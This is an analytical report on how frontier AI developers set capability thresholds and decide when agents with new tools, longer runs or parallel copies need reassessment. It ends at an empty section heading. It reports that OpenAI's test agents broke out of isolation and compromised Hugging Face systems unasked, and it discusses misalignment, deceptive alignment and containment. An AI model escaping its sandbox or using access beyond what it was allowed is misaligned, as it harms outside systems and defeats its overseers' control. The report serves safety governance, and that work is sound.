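# Capability Thresholds, Required Safeguards and Staged Release When AI Agents Gain Autonomy or Tools

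## What capability thresholds are and why tools and autonomy matter to them

A capability threshold is a specified level of ability at which an AI system could cause severe harm unless its developer adds safeguards. Companies that build the most advanced models, usually called frontier models, set these thresholds in public policies and commit to particular protections once a system reaches them. One threshold might be the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and another the ability to break into well-defended computers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has the Responsible Scaling Policy.

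Companies began to publish these documents in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research organization that first proposed them. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had promised to write such a policy, and four more joined later, so at least eight of those twenty were missing from METR's count. The dangers cited most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Fewer companies test whether a model could copy itself to other servers and keep running there.

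### The same weights in three settings

In the narrow sense, a model is a file of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training and turn input text into output text. What the model can do depends a good deal on the system it runs in.

Suppose someone asks a chat model about a flaw in the software that runs a company's mail server. The model explains the flaw and perhaps writes some code. Nothing further happens unless the person runs the code, reads the error message and comes back with another question, so the person's skill and patience limit the damage.

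Now a developer places the same weights inside a scaffold, which is software that runs the model's output as a command, feeds the result back and repeats. The model's tools are the things it can use through the scaffold, such as a terminal for typed commands, a browser, a folder of files or an email account. With a terminal and a network connection, the model's commands can reach the mail server directly. A model that uses a scaffold and tools to pursue a goal is an agent, and its tool scope is everything it can reach or change.

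In the third setting, the developer leaves the agent running unattended for a day, using the same model weights as in the chat window. The scaffold keeps notes, so the agent can work on tasks too long to fit in the model's context window. It can also recover from many failed attempts. Nobody approves its steps, so if one is a mistake, or something the developer would have forbidden, the agent may build on it for hours before anyone looks. An agent's autonomy is how long and how far it acts without a person directing or approving its steps.

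The first version of OpenAI's framework (2023) used a similar scale. The lowest level covered models that take single actions on explicit instruction. A higher level covered models that chain actions together and acquire resources, for instance by renting a cloud server. The highest covered models that could survive and replicate with minimal human instruction.

### If a system can do this, then the company must do that

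A framework is a set of conditional promises. In each one, the company names an ability and says what it will have in place before it proceeds with a system that has it. The framework links five parts: a threat model, a threshold, an evaluation, a safeguard and a decision.

The threat model describes how the harm would come about, including who would act and what the AI would add. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or if the economic losses would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if, among other conditions, it can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm and measure progress along that path.

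Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) derives its thresholds from threat models. It identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defines each critical capability level (CCL) as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to follow one. Some CCLs have tracked capability levels (TCLs) below them, for harm that is significant but not severe. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two thresholds, High for capabilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and Critical for capabilities that could open unprecedented ones.

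To check whether a model may have crossed a threshold, OpenAI runs automated tests and decides in advance which scores would indicate this. If the scores leave doubt, it can order slower evaluations by human experts. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels to catch a model that might reach one before the next full assessment. Both companies rely on judgment as well as scores. OpenAI calls its determination a holistic judgment, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

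If a company concludes that a system has crossed a capability threshold, it must put the promised safeguards in place. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for systems with High capability, and during development as well for those with Critical capability. A safeguard can be a trained refusal, a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, a restriction on who gets access, monitoring, or isolation from the network.

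Finally, someone has to decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. The outside commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section thin and objects that the company still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The same objection largely applies to OpenAI, since the company that wants to release the model also decides whether it has met its own condition for doing so.

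A conditional commitment lets a company bind itself before it knows when, or whether, a dangerous ability will arrive, but it works only if someone notices the ability in time. In practice, the condition has loosened from "if the model has the ability" to "if we cannot rule it out". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for Californian and European law, reports that the company has treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they were. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) records that the company did so again in August 2026, when it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

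### The frameworks from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI published its beta framework on December 18, 2023. It graded four categories of risk (cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and "model autonomy") from low to critical. Under the framework, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or below.

Version 2 followed on April 15, 2025. OpenAI dropped the low and medium grades, removed persuasion from the framework and split model autonomy into parts. AI self-improvement remained a Tracked Category. Long-range autonomy (carrying out a long sequence of harmful actions without human direction) and autonomous replication became "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies but for which it sets no High or Critical threshold because, it said, the threat models were not yet mature enough. OpenAI reported at the launch of o3 and o4-mini, the first models released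 under version 2, that neither reached High in any tracked category. In September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra became the first model the company designated Critical.

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, dated May 17, 2024, gave autonomy its own domain, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research (Google DeepMind, 2024). Version 2.0, dated February 4, 2025, addressed misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.0, dated September 22, 2025, defined the critical capability levels more sharply and described risk assessment more fully. Version 3.1, dated April 17, 2026, introduced tracked capability levels and merged misalignment into the machine learning research domain.

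Google DeepMind and OpenAI both began with autonomy as a separate heading, but neither keeps thresholds under that heading in its main framework today. They now treat autonomy as contributing to other risks. Google DeepMind lists agency and tool use among the "cross-cutting capabilities" that its assessments must consider. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses autonomy to grade loss of control, along with a model's ability to deceive and its potential for unauthorized action, but OpenAI describes most of that scale as exploratory.

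The change is defensible because autonomy is dangerous mainly in combination with something else, such as skill at breaking into computers. An agent that tidies spreadsheets unattended for a week threatens nobody. The drawback is that lengthening an agent's runs from an hour to a week does not by itself cross any High, Critical or CCL threshold.

### What a system can do, tends to do and can reach

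When Google DeepMind looks for risks, it considers a system's "capabilities, propensities, and affordances", meaning what the system can do, what it tends to do, and what it has the means and permission to reach.

Testers measure capability by elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing budget to get the best performance they can. They assess tendency by observing how the system behaves without that pressure, including whether it keeps to its instructions and what it does when a task turns out to be blocked. A capability score does not show how often a model that can write a working attack would do so unasked, which might be in one run out of a million or in every run where legitimate methods fail. Access depends on configuration, so an engineer can determine it by listing the credentials, network routes and files that an agent has.

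The list may be wrong, though, and a capable agent can make it wrong by gaining access it was not given. During internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, agents running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target that company, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running code, limits access only for systems that cannot break out of it, so any estimate of an agent's access depends partly on an estimate of its capability.

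The three factors also matter to different degrees in misuse and misaligned action. In misuse, a person supplies the intention, so the model's own tendency matters mostly in whether it refuses. That tendency matters far more in misaligned action, where the system itself takes unauthorized steps. OpenAI's list of arguments for the safety of a possibly misaligned model covers all three factors. The company can argue that the model is unable to act autonomously, that its training has given it sound values or reliable obedience, that human and automated overseers would catch it, or that it lacks the internet connection, credentials or lasting memory needed to do the damage. One of these arguments can succeed where another fails. For example, a very capable agent may still be safe to run in a setting where it can't reach anything of value, provided the containment holds.

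Thresholds put capability first. Google DeepMind deems a model acceptable for development and deployment if it has reached none of the levels, because it should then lack the abilities that the severe scenarios require. Under this framework, tendency and access affect the decision only after a model has reached a threshold, so a mistaken capability result can lead to a system being approved before anyone has considered either.

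### Thresholds for models, risks from systems

Most thresholds describe what "the model" can do, and regulation takes a similar approach. METR notes that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies define their risk tiers by model capabilities and may add tendencies and other measures.

The practice has some merit, because weights stay fixed while the products around them change from week to week, and no company could fully assess every combination of tools. A model that cannot carry out an attack with the best scaffold available is also very unlikely to manage one from a chat window. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both aim for this kind of worst-case test. OpenAI uses the best scaffolds it can find and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Google DeepMind adds scaffolding and extra computing power at run time to estimate what systems built on the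 model could do. A few thresholds also mention tools. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity includes the phrase "tool-augmented model", which OpenAI has kept since 2023.

But the worst case changes as scaffolds and elicitation techniques improve, so OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A model below a threshold can cross it months later without further training. Google DeepMind expects any acceleration of AI research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone", and uses this to argue against the costliest protection for the weights at that capability level. If it is right, the ability belongs to an organization's combination of models, code and staff, and testing one model will measure only part of it.

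Access raises a separate problem that better elicitation cannot fix, because greater access can increase the harm an agent could do without changing its capability. For example, an agent with a read-only copy of a payroll database could do far more harm if it were given the administrator's password to the live one, but its position relative to every capability threshold would stay the same. Longer running time has a similar effect, since it allows more attempts and more chances for an error to spread before a person steps in.

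OpenAI has acknowledged at least some of this. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework, most of which Axios dated to 2023, as models approached the Critical thresholds. The same day, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new version should better reflect the environments in which models operate. It had already adopted a rule that depends on both the model and its environment. If a model is at least as capable as one called Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring for every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) that involves tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring for any use with tools.

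## Deciding whether a change needs a new assessment

After a company tests a system, engineers train the model further, product teams give it new tools, and customers build their own agents around it. Repeating every dangerous-capability test after each change would be impractical, so the frameworks set rules for which changes call for a new assessment. OpenAI ties its rule to deployments, Google DeepMind to versions of the model, and Anthropic largely to a schedule. These rules lead to similar decisions when a company trains a much stronger model, but they conflict or don't apply when the weights stay the same and the agent gets more time or more access.

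### The rules at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

OpenAI applies version 2 of its Preparedness Framework to any new or updated deployment that meets two conditions. The deployment must have a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, and no existing Safeguards Report may already deal with the risks at that threshold. A Safeguards Report is the internal document in which OpenAI argues that its protections are sufficient. A second product built on a model that OpenAI already treats as High may therefore need nothing new, provided the old report fits it. OpenAI gives four examples of what the framework covers:

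- every frontier model that it plans to release to outside users
- any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, including "significant agents deployed only internally"
- a significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions, such as allowing fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), releasing the weights or adding significant new features, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply
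- an incremental update, or a distilled model (a smaller model that learns to imitate a larger one), with an unexpectedly significant gain in capability

The second example puts an internal agent in scope because of its capabilities, so an ordinary agent with powerful credentials would have to qualify under changed deployment conditions instead. OpenAI adds in a footnote that a model it distills, fine-tunes or compresses from one below High will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. Once a deployment is in scope, the model goes through the automated tests, and the group receives the results in a Capabilities Report.

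OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also requires the company to update its report on a model subject to the European Union's AI Act if it has reason to think that its grounds for accepting the model's risk no longer hold. The framework's examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a serious incident, and uses or "integrations into OpenAI's systems" that materially increase risk. The last example comes close to a trigger based on access.

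Google DeepMind runs a full test against its capability levels, called a critical capability assessment, before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. It screens later versions first. After a round of post-training (the training that follows the main run), the company compares the new checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, with the last one that had a full assessment. It looks at the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and may run light versions of the dangerous-capability tests. It does a new full assessment only if the model has meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance, and if it also believes that the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

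This rule allows some use of a model before its first full assessment. Google DeepMind may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance function would accept the risk even if the model had reached a critical level. The fixed deadline applies to external release, so employees may use a model before then. Google DeepMind requires a review before high-risk internal uses, such as automating machine learning research, but only for models that have already reached a level in the machine learning research and misalignment domain.

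Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers its models pose and the safeguards it has in place. Each report covers all models publicly available at a cut-off date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically counts as one of these. These rules come from version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2.

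Anthropic must publish an analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model it judges significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analyzed in public. The second is when it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater misalignment or research-automation risks than those models do. It must then publish within 30 days of the finding, regardless of when employees began using the model. The policy sets these deadlines for publishing an analysis but has no separate rule on when Anthropic must rerun its tests. In practice, the company does more than the schedule requires, since its *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on reviewing models before internal deployment.

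### Five changes to a coding agent

Suppose a company sells a coding agent that works in a customer's code repository, runs commands in a terminal and must stop after an hour. The company assessed the model fully before release and found it below every threshold. It now makes five changes, one after another.

**New weights.** If the weights come from a new frontier training run, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both require an assessment before general release. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it judges the model significantly more capable; otherwise, it covers the model in the next Risk Report. If the weights are an update of the same base model, all three companies have to judge how much it has improved. Google DeepMind has the most definite procedure, because it makes this comparison when it finishes the post-training run.

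**A longer running time.** The company raises the limit on running time from one hour to 24. None of the three developers lists this as a reason to reassess a customer product. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could still decide that the deployment conditions have changed significantly, or that the longer limit has produced a more capable agentic system. A product team could reply that OpenAI tests models with the best scaffolds available, so the earlier results already cover a day-long run. Whether they do depends on how long the test runs lasted. Google DeepMind would have nothing to screen, because the new limit involves no post-training run or new checkpoint.

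**A browser with login access** lets the agent act inside the customer's accounts. OpenAI could count this as a significant new feature. The case for a new assessment would be stronger if OpenAI had already rated the model High, because the safeguards it lists against a misaligned model include limits on internet access and credentials. A Safeguards Report that relied on those limits would no longer fit an agent that can log in to accounts. A model below High may have no such report, and its capability results may well still hold.

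One of Anthropic's thresholds, labelled "capability or usage", concerns systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", along with a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. An agent could cross this threshold by gaining access, with no change to its weights. However, Anthropic's policy does not require a check when access changes. Reports can be six months apart, and a report's cut-off date can be 30 days before its publication, so almost seven months could pass before a report covers a change that just missed the previous cut-off.

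**Twenty copies of the agent now work in parallel and read each other's findings.** None of the companies lists this as a trigger for a new assessment. OpenAI's wording is the most flexible, since its second example concerns an "agentic system", which could describe twenty cooperating copies. Google DeepMind expects the acceleration of AI research to come from combinations of models and workflows, but it compares single checkpoints when deciding whether to reassess.

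OpenAI explicitly mentions customer fine-tuning, but it still has to judge whether the old reports apply. Any argument that relies on trained refusals would need to be rechecked, since a customer's training might weaken them. Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not say whether a customer's fine-tuned copy counts as a new version or a new model.

In the table, "judgment" means that a general rule could cover the change if someone at the company decides that it does.

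| Change to the agent | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier model | Clear trigger before external release | Clear trigger before first external deployment, except some low-risk releases | Judgment on a separate analysis; otherwise the next Risk Report |
| Update of the same base model | Judgment: is the gain unexpectedly significant? | Screening, then judgment | Judgment on a separate analysis; otherwise the next Risk Report |
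| Longer running time | Judgment; not named | No mention | No mention for customer products; large-scale autonomous research inside the company is always in scope |
| Browser with login access | Judgment, as a "significant" new feature | No mention | Access is part of one threshold, but a change of access sets no deadline |
| Parallel copies with shared notes | Judgment; not named | No mention | No mention |
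| Customer fine-tuning | Named; judgment on whether the old reports still apply | No mention | No mention |

"No mention" of a change does not rule out a review. Google DeepMind describes its framework as a complement to other safety practices, and a security team would presumably review a browser that holds customers' passwords. But the team would not necessarily check whether the agent has moved closer to causing severe harm, which is what the framework is for.

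### Where the rules can fail

A series of small changes can add up to a large one without triggering an assessment if each model is compared only with the one before it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force from May of that year, required comprehensive testing after a fourfold gain in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing used in training with improvements in efficiency. If a company makes five updates that each add 35 percent, no single update comes near fourfold, but the fifth model has about 4.5 times the effective compute of the original. Anthropic avoided this problem by comparing each model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment, and Google DeepMind uses the same kind of baseline today.

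OpenAI gives no baseline for incremental updates. Its word "unexpectedly" is also a problem, because a steady rise that the company forecast correctly is not unexpected. The general rule about a plausible chance of reaching a threshold should still cover the final update, but only if someone applies it to the total rise and not to the latest step.

The gap is wider for permissions. An agent's time limit can double repeatedly, from one hour to sixteen, while it gains access first to the issue tracker, then to the test server and finally to the live system. Google DeepMind's baseline doesn't catch this, because the model checkpoint stays the same. OpenAI's rule does provide a fixed point of comparison, because the test is whether the existing reports still apply, but someone has to check this even after a change that looks trivial.

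Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. These records could help in deciding whether a change needs a new assessment. If one condition were the agent gaining credentials for live systems, an engineer could check each new permission against it in minutes. The framework gives no examples of these conditions, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's are this specific.

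An AI company's rule for reassessment can also miss changes made by customers and other outside developers. A developer who buys access to a model can run it in a loop for a week, connect it to a browser and give it a company credit card. The AI company has deployed nothing new, so its rule doesn't trigger an assessment. The developer knows what the agent can reach but has probably never seen the detailed results of the capability tests.

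AI companies deal with improvements in outside scaffolding mostly by anticipating them in their worst-case tests. According to METR, Meta tests its model with the tools and scaffolding that a particular attacker might use. This works for scaffolds that already exist or that testers can foresee. For later ones, OpenAI monitors new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed", while Google DeepMind draws on monitoring after release. Neither company sets a deadline for reassessing a model after an outside scaffold improves.

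The rules also depend on words that nobody has to define. OpenAI's four examples use "significant" four times and "substantial" once, without a scale for either. Google DeepMind defines a "material capability increase", but the definition relies on "meaningful" capabilities and "material" gains that could "materially undermine" its justification. Its only example is a version that reaches a critical level its predecessor had not reached. The light tests can give an early indication of this, but to know for certain, the company would need to run the full assessment, and the definition is meant to help it decide whether to do so.

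It also matters who decides whether a change needs a new assessment. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases, but a case reaches the group only if someone closer to the product recognizes the ambiguity, and an assessment might delay that person's own launch. At Anthropic, a named officer makes judgment calls on how to interpret the policy. Google DeepMind does not say who decides whether a change is material.

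The old fourfold rule gave an employee or outside reviewer much more to check than "significantly more capable" does, but there is a reasonable case for loose wording, because exact numbers go out of date. Anthropic's policy still contained the rule in 2025, but the company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 has no equivalent. A company could keep the flexible wording and publish a few worked examples of past changes it did and did not count as significant.

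### Compute, capability, time and permission

METR found in December 2025 that nine of the twelve published policies dealt with when or how often to evaluate. A company can tie that timing to training compute, a jump in capability, elapsed time or a change in what the agent is allowed to do.

Compute is a convenient measure because the figure is hard to dispute and a company knows it before anyone tests the model. Naver, a South Korean technology company, aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance rises sixfold, and treats the amount of compute as one indicator of capability. But training compute has become a weaker guide. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. None of the last four changes to the coding agent would affect the compute figure unless the company counted its customers' fine-tuning.

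A trigger based on capability is closer to what the thresholds describe. Magic, a company that develops coding models, requires itself to add a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations to its policy before substantial further development once a model scores above 50 percent on a public coding benchmark. G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, presumes that its model is below a threshold if it scores lower on benchmarks than an outside company's model that evaluators have already placed definitively below that threshold. Both rules are easy to apply, but a general benchmark can miss a gain in one dangerous skill, and the score depends on the scaffold the testers used. G42's rule also assumes that the two models have similar strengths.

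Elapsed time is the only one of the four that doesn't require anyone to decide whether something important has changed. Reassessing at set intervals accounts for accumulated small updates and improvements in outsiders' scaffolds, which is why Anthropic once required comprehensive testing after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other enhancements. The company used calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of those improvements. It lengthened the interval from three months after finding, according to the policy's change log, that the shorter one pushed teams to evaluate often at the expense of thorough testing and better methods. With a longer interval, however, an agent can gain a dangerous permission the day after an assessment and keep it for months before the next one.

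Exemptions can also weaken a time-based rule. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. A coding agent that had gained a browser, a longer time limit and twenty parallel copies might qualify for that exemption, because its underlying model would be the same. An update would then depend on the separate rule about riskier uses and integrations.

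Permission changes are the easiest to observe, because an engineer has to make them and the system can log each one. OpenAI turned to this kind of trigger after the Hugging Face incident, when it paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then examined workloads one by one before letting them resume. Until then, it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run with tools. The monitoring rules it adopted afterwards depend on both tool use and the model's capability. They determine when OpenAI must monitor a model, but not when it must reassess one.

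The objection to permission triggers is that they would occur too often. A busy engineering team may change an agent's access many times a day, and most of the changes are harmless. Combining permission with capability, as OpenAI's monitoring rules do, avoids many of these reviews, because a weak model can be given a new tool without one. For a strong model, a few changes could prompt a brief check: credentials for live systems, open internet access, the ability to spend money or start more copies of itself, and a large increase in unattended running time. A full assessment would follow only if the check showed that the previous assessment no longer described the system.

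No single one of the four triggers is enough for an agent. Capability comparisons suit new weights, permission checks suit new tools and longer runs, and reassessment on a fixed date catches what both miss, including scaffolds that outsiders build. All of them work better if the company keeps a record of what it assessed: the checkpoint, the scaffold, the tools and credentials, the longest run, the number of copies and whether customers could fine-tune the model. Engineers can then compare each proposed change with that record rather than with last week's configuration.

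## Testing the model together with its tools

Suppose the comparison shows that the last assessment no longer describes the coding agent, which now runs for 24 hours, logs in to websites and works as twenty copies. The company must test whether the new system reaches a capability threshold. The main risk is that the test will be too weak, because an agent tested with poor tools or too little time will seem safe even if it is dangerous.

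### Tools, scaffolds and refusals

The agent under test should have every tool the product will have, plus any that an attacker could easily add. For the coding agent, this means a terminal, a browser with working test accounts, and shared notes, all running against a replica of a customer's systems. Testers who leave out the browser because it is hard to reproduce are testing the old agent again. OpenAI matches its tests to the attacker in each threat model. It uses the most capable settings and would also fine-tune the model if it planned to release the weights, since attackers could then do the same.

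Testers can't know in advance which scaffold will make a model perform best. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks that involve browsing and reading files, with three attempts per question. One scaffold, ReAct, was a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again, while the other two separated planning from acting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds. This gap excludes runs affected by a software defect and shrinks to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The ReAct agent also had different tools, which may explain part of the gap. The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

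Commercial scaffolds improve a model's performance in some tests but not in others. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on a set of software engineering tasks in a standardized scaffold and 55.4 percent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. But METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no significant advantage for either product over METR's general-purpose scaffolds. When METR resampled its data, Claude Code beat the ReAct scaffold in 50.7 percent of the samples, and OpenAI's Codex beat METR's scaffold for GPT-5 in only 14.5 percent. One possible reason for METR's result is that companies design these products for people who check in often, whereas METR's agents worked alone.

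Random variation between runs can also look like a scaffold effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold changed one model's result by four tasks out of 15, but an identical rerun of another model changed its result by two. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends evaluating a model with several scaffolds, because on some benchmarks the choice of scaffold affects which models score best. For a threshold decision, the best repeatable score matters more than the average, since an attacker will use whichever scaffold works.

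Testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, as OpenAI does, keeps evaluators from mistaking a refusal for an inability. Both score as failures, but an attacker who gets past a refusal can still use the ability. The company considers refusals later, when it judges its safeguards. The version that almost never refuses is also the most dangerous one to connect to real tools, so the test may need stronger isolation than the product. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to outside testers who run its higher-risk evaluations.

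### How many attempts to allow

Many attacks need to succeed only once. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that solves a task 5 percent of the time therefore has a 64 percent chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts, and a 99.4 percent chance in 100 attempts.

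By the same formula, a short test can easily miss an ability. An agent with a 5 percent success rate has a 77 percent chance of failing all five of five attempts, and testers need 59 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran each task five times per condition and counted it as within a model's reach only after at least two successes. This rule excludes flukes when comparing generations of models, but it would be a poor rule for a threshold, because an agent that succeeds 5 percent of the time would meet it in only about 2 percent of five-attempt tests.

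All these figures assume that attempts are independent, which is often untrue. An average success rate of 5 percent may come from an agent that always breaks into one target in twenty and never into the others, in which case more attempts add nothing. Testers can detect this by recording success separately for each task. A failed attempt can also affect later ones by changing the target, for example by locking an account or alerting a defender.

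Attempts by the same model also tend to repeat the same mistakes. McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers up to 999 times within a run, but stopped the run after three equivalent answers in a row. When the models weren't told whether they were right, at least 92 percent of runs ended this way on four of the five benchmarks. Fresh runs should vary more than resubmissions within one run, but they still use the same weights.

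Repeated attempts also help less when nobody can tell which one succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated attempts added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9 points when it was not. An agent trying to log in to a server gets that feedback from the server.

If the twenty copies of the coding agent work separately and the other conditions hold, 64 percent is a fair estimate of the chance that at least one succeeds. Once they share notes, the formula no longer applies, and its estimate could be too high or too low. One copy that finds a password can share it with the rest, but a false lead can mislead all twenty. The company should therefore test the twenty copies as one system, several times, rather than calculate the result from a single copy's score.

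The arithmetic applies to accidents too. If one run in a thousand deletes something it shouldn't, and runs are independent, the chance of at least one such deletion in a thousand runs is 63 percent. Twenty copies that each do one run a day would complete a thousand runs in fifty days.

### How much computing to allow

Testers usually cap the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, because tokens cost money, but a low cap can hide an ability. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), working with the security company Irregular, found that about 8 percent of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens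 and might reach 30 percent with 50 million, which could put it over a threshold. Runs with the larger limit cost about $10 on average, so an attacker could make a hundred attempts for around $1,000.

Longer tasks need larger token budgets, which matters for an agent whose time limit has risen from one hour to 24. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated how long a task a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measuring length by the time a skilled person would take. For one recent model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. No model finished a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

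The benefit varies with the task. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one ReAct-style scaffold, with a larger budget for each benchmark than published evaluations typically use. They also compared one long run with ten short runs that split the same total budget. The table gives averages across the models.

| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain in points | Solved by one long run | Solved by at least one of ten short runs |
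|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual token budgets were already large. That does not explain why scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, barely rose between 16,000 and 10 million tokens. On AISI's cyber tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. Ten short runs beat one long run on average, but newer models benefited less from the split. On FrontierMath, which had only twelve tasks in this study, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs. A company that plans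 to let its agent run for a day therefore needs to test day-long runs, because many short ones may miss what the agent can do with more time.

Other studies also found that extra computing doesn't always help. When METR quadrupled the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code to 32 million, its preliminary result barely changed. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), agents did better on an offensive security benchmark as spending rose, but on a defensive one, more expensive runs did not reliably do better. The defensive agents often ran more searches after they had already missed the key evidence.

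Testers can choose a token budget by plotting success against tokens used and raising the budget until the curve flattens. If they run out of money first, the last score is only a lower bound. Irregular suggests another measure, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost per success should fall at first as the budget grows, then rise as agents spend more on runs that are unlikely to succeed. The budget with the lowest cost per success gives an attacker the best value, but a government with a particular target might pay much more.

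### Leaving a margin and calling in experts

A test covers only the scaffolds and budgets available at the time, so the company needs a safety buffer between the score that prompts action and the threshold. Google DeepMind reasons that others may put far more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than its own testers do. If progress outpaces its safety buffer, it may test more often or move its alert thresholds. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect any other group to try much harder than it does. It may also use its own rate of progress in that area as evidence.

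In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR aggressively extrapolated its measure of task length over the next six months. It concluded that further development would pose low risk from the threats it considered if the trend held, but it could not rule out a sudden break. METR also relied partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation.

Neither OpenAI's framework nor Google DeepMind's specifies how large the margin should be. The relationship between tokens and success gives a rough starting point. In AISI's example, raising the success rate from 5 to 30 percent takes between four and five doublings of the token budget, or a little over five percentage points per doubling. If the company expects attackers to spend four times as much within a few months, it should allow for about eleven more points. Gains from new scaffolds are harder to forecast, but the spread in results among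 scaffolds already tested gives some idea of how large those gains might be.

When automated scores leave doubt, OpenAI can order slower evaluations, which may involve experts who try to misuse the model, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. Google DeepMind involves internal and external experts as needed once a model reaches an alert threshold. A company has good reason to use experts when a score is close to the threshold, when the success curve is still rising or when scaffolds give very different results. Experts are also useful when the agent fails at one step that a person could easily do, because an automated test of the agent alone will count the whole attack as a failure.

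### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

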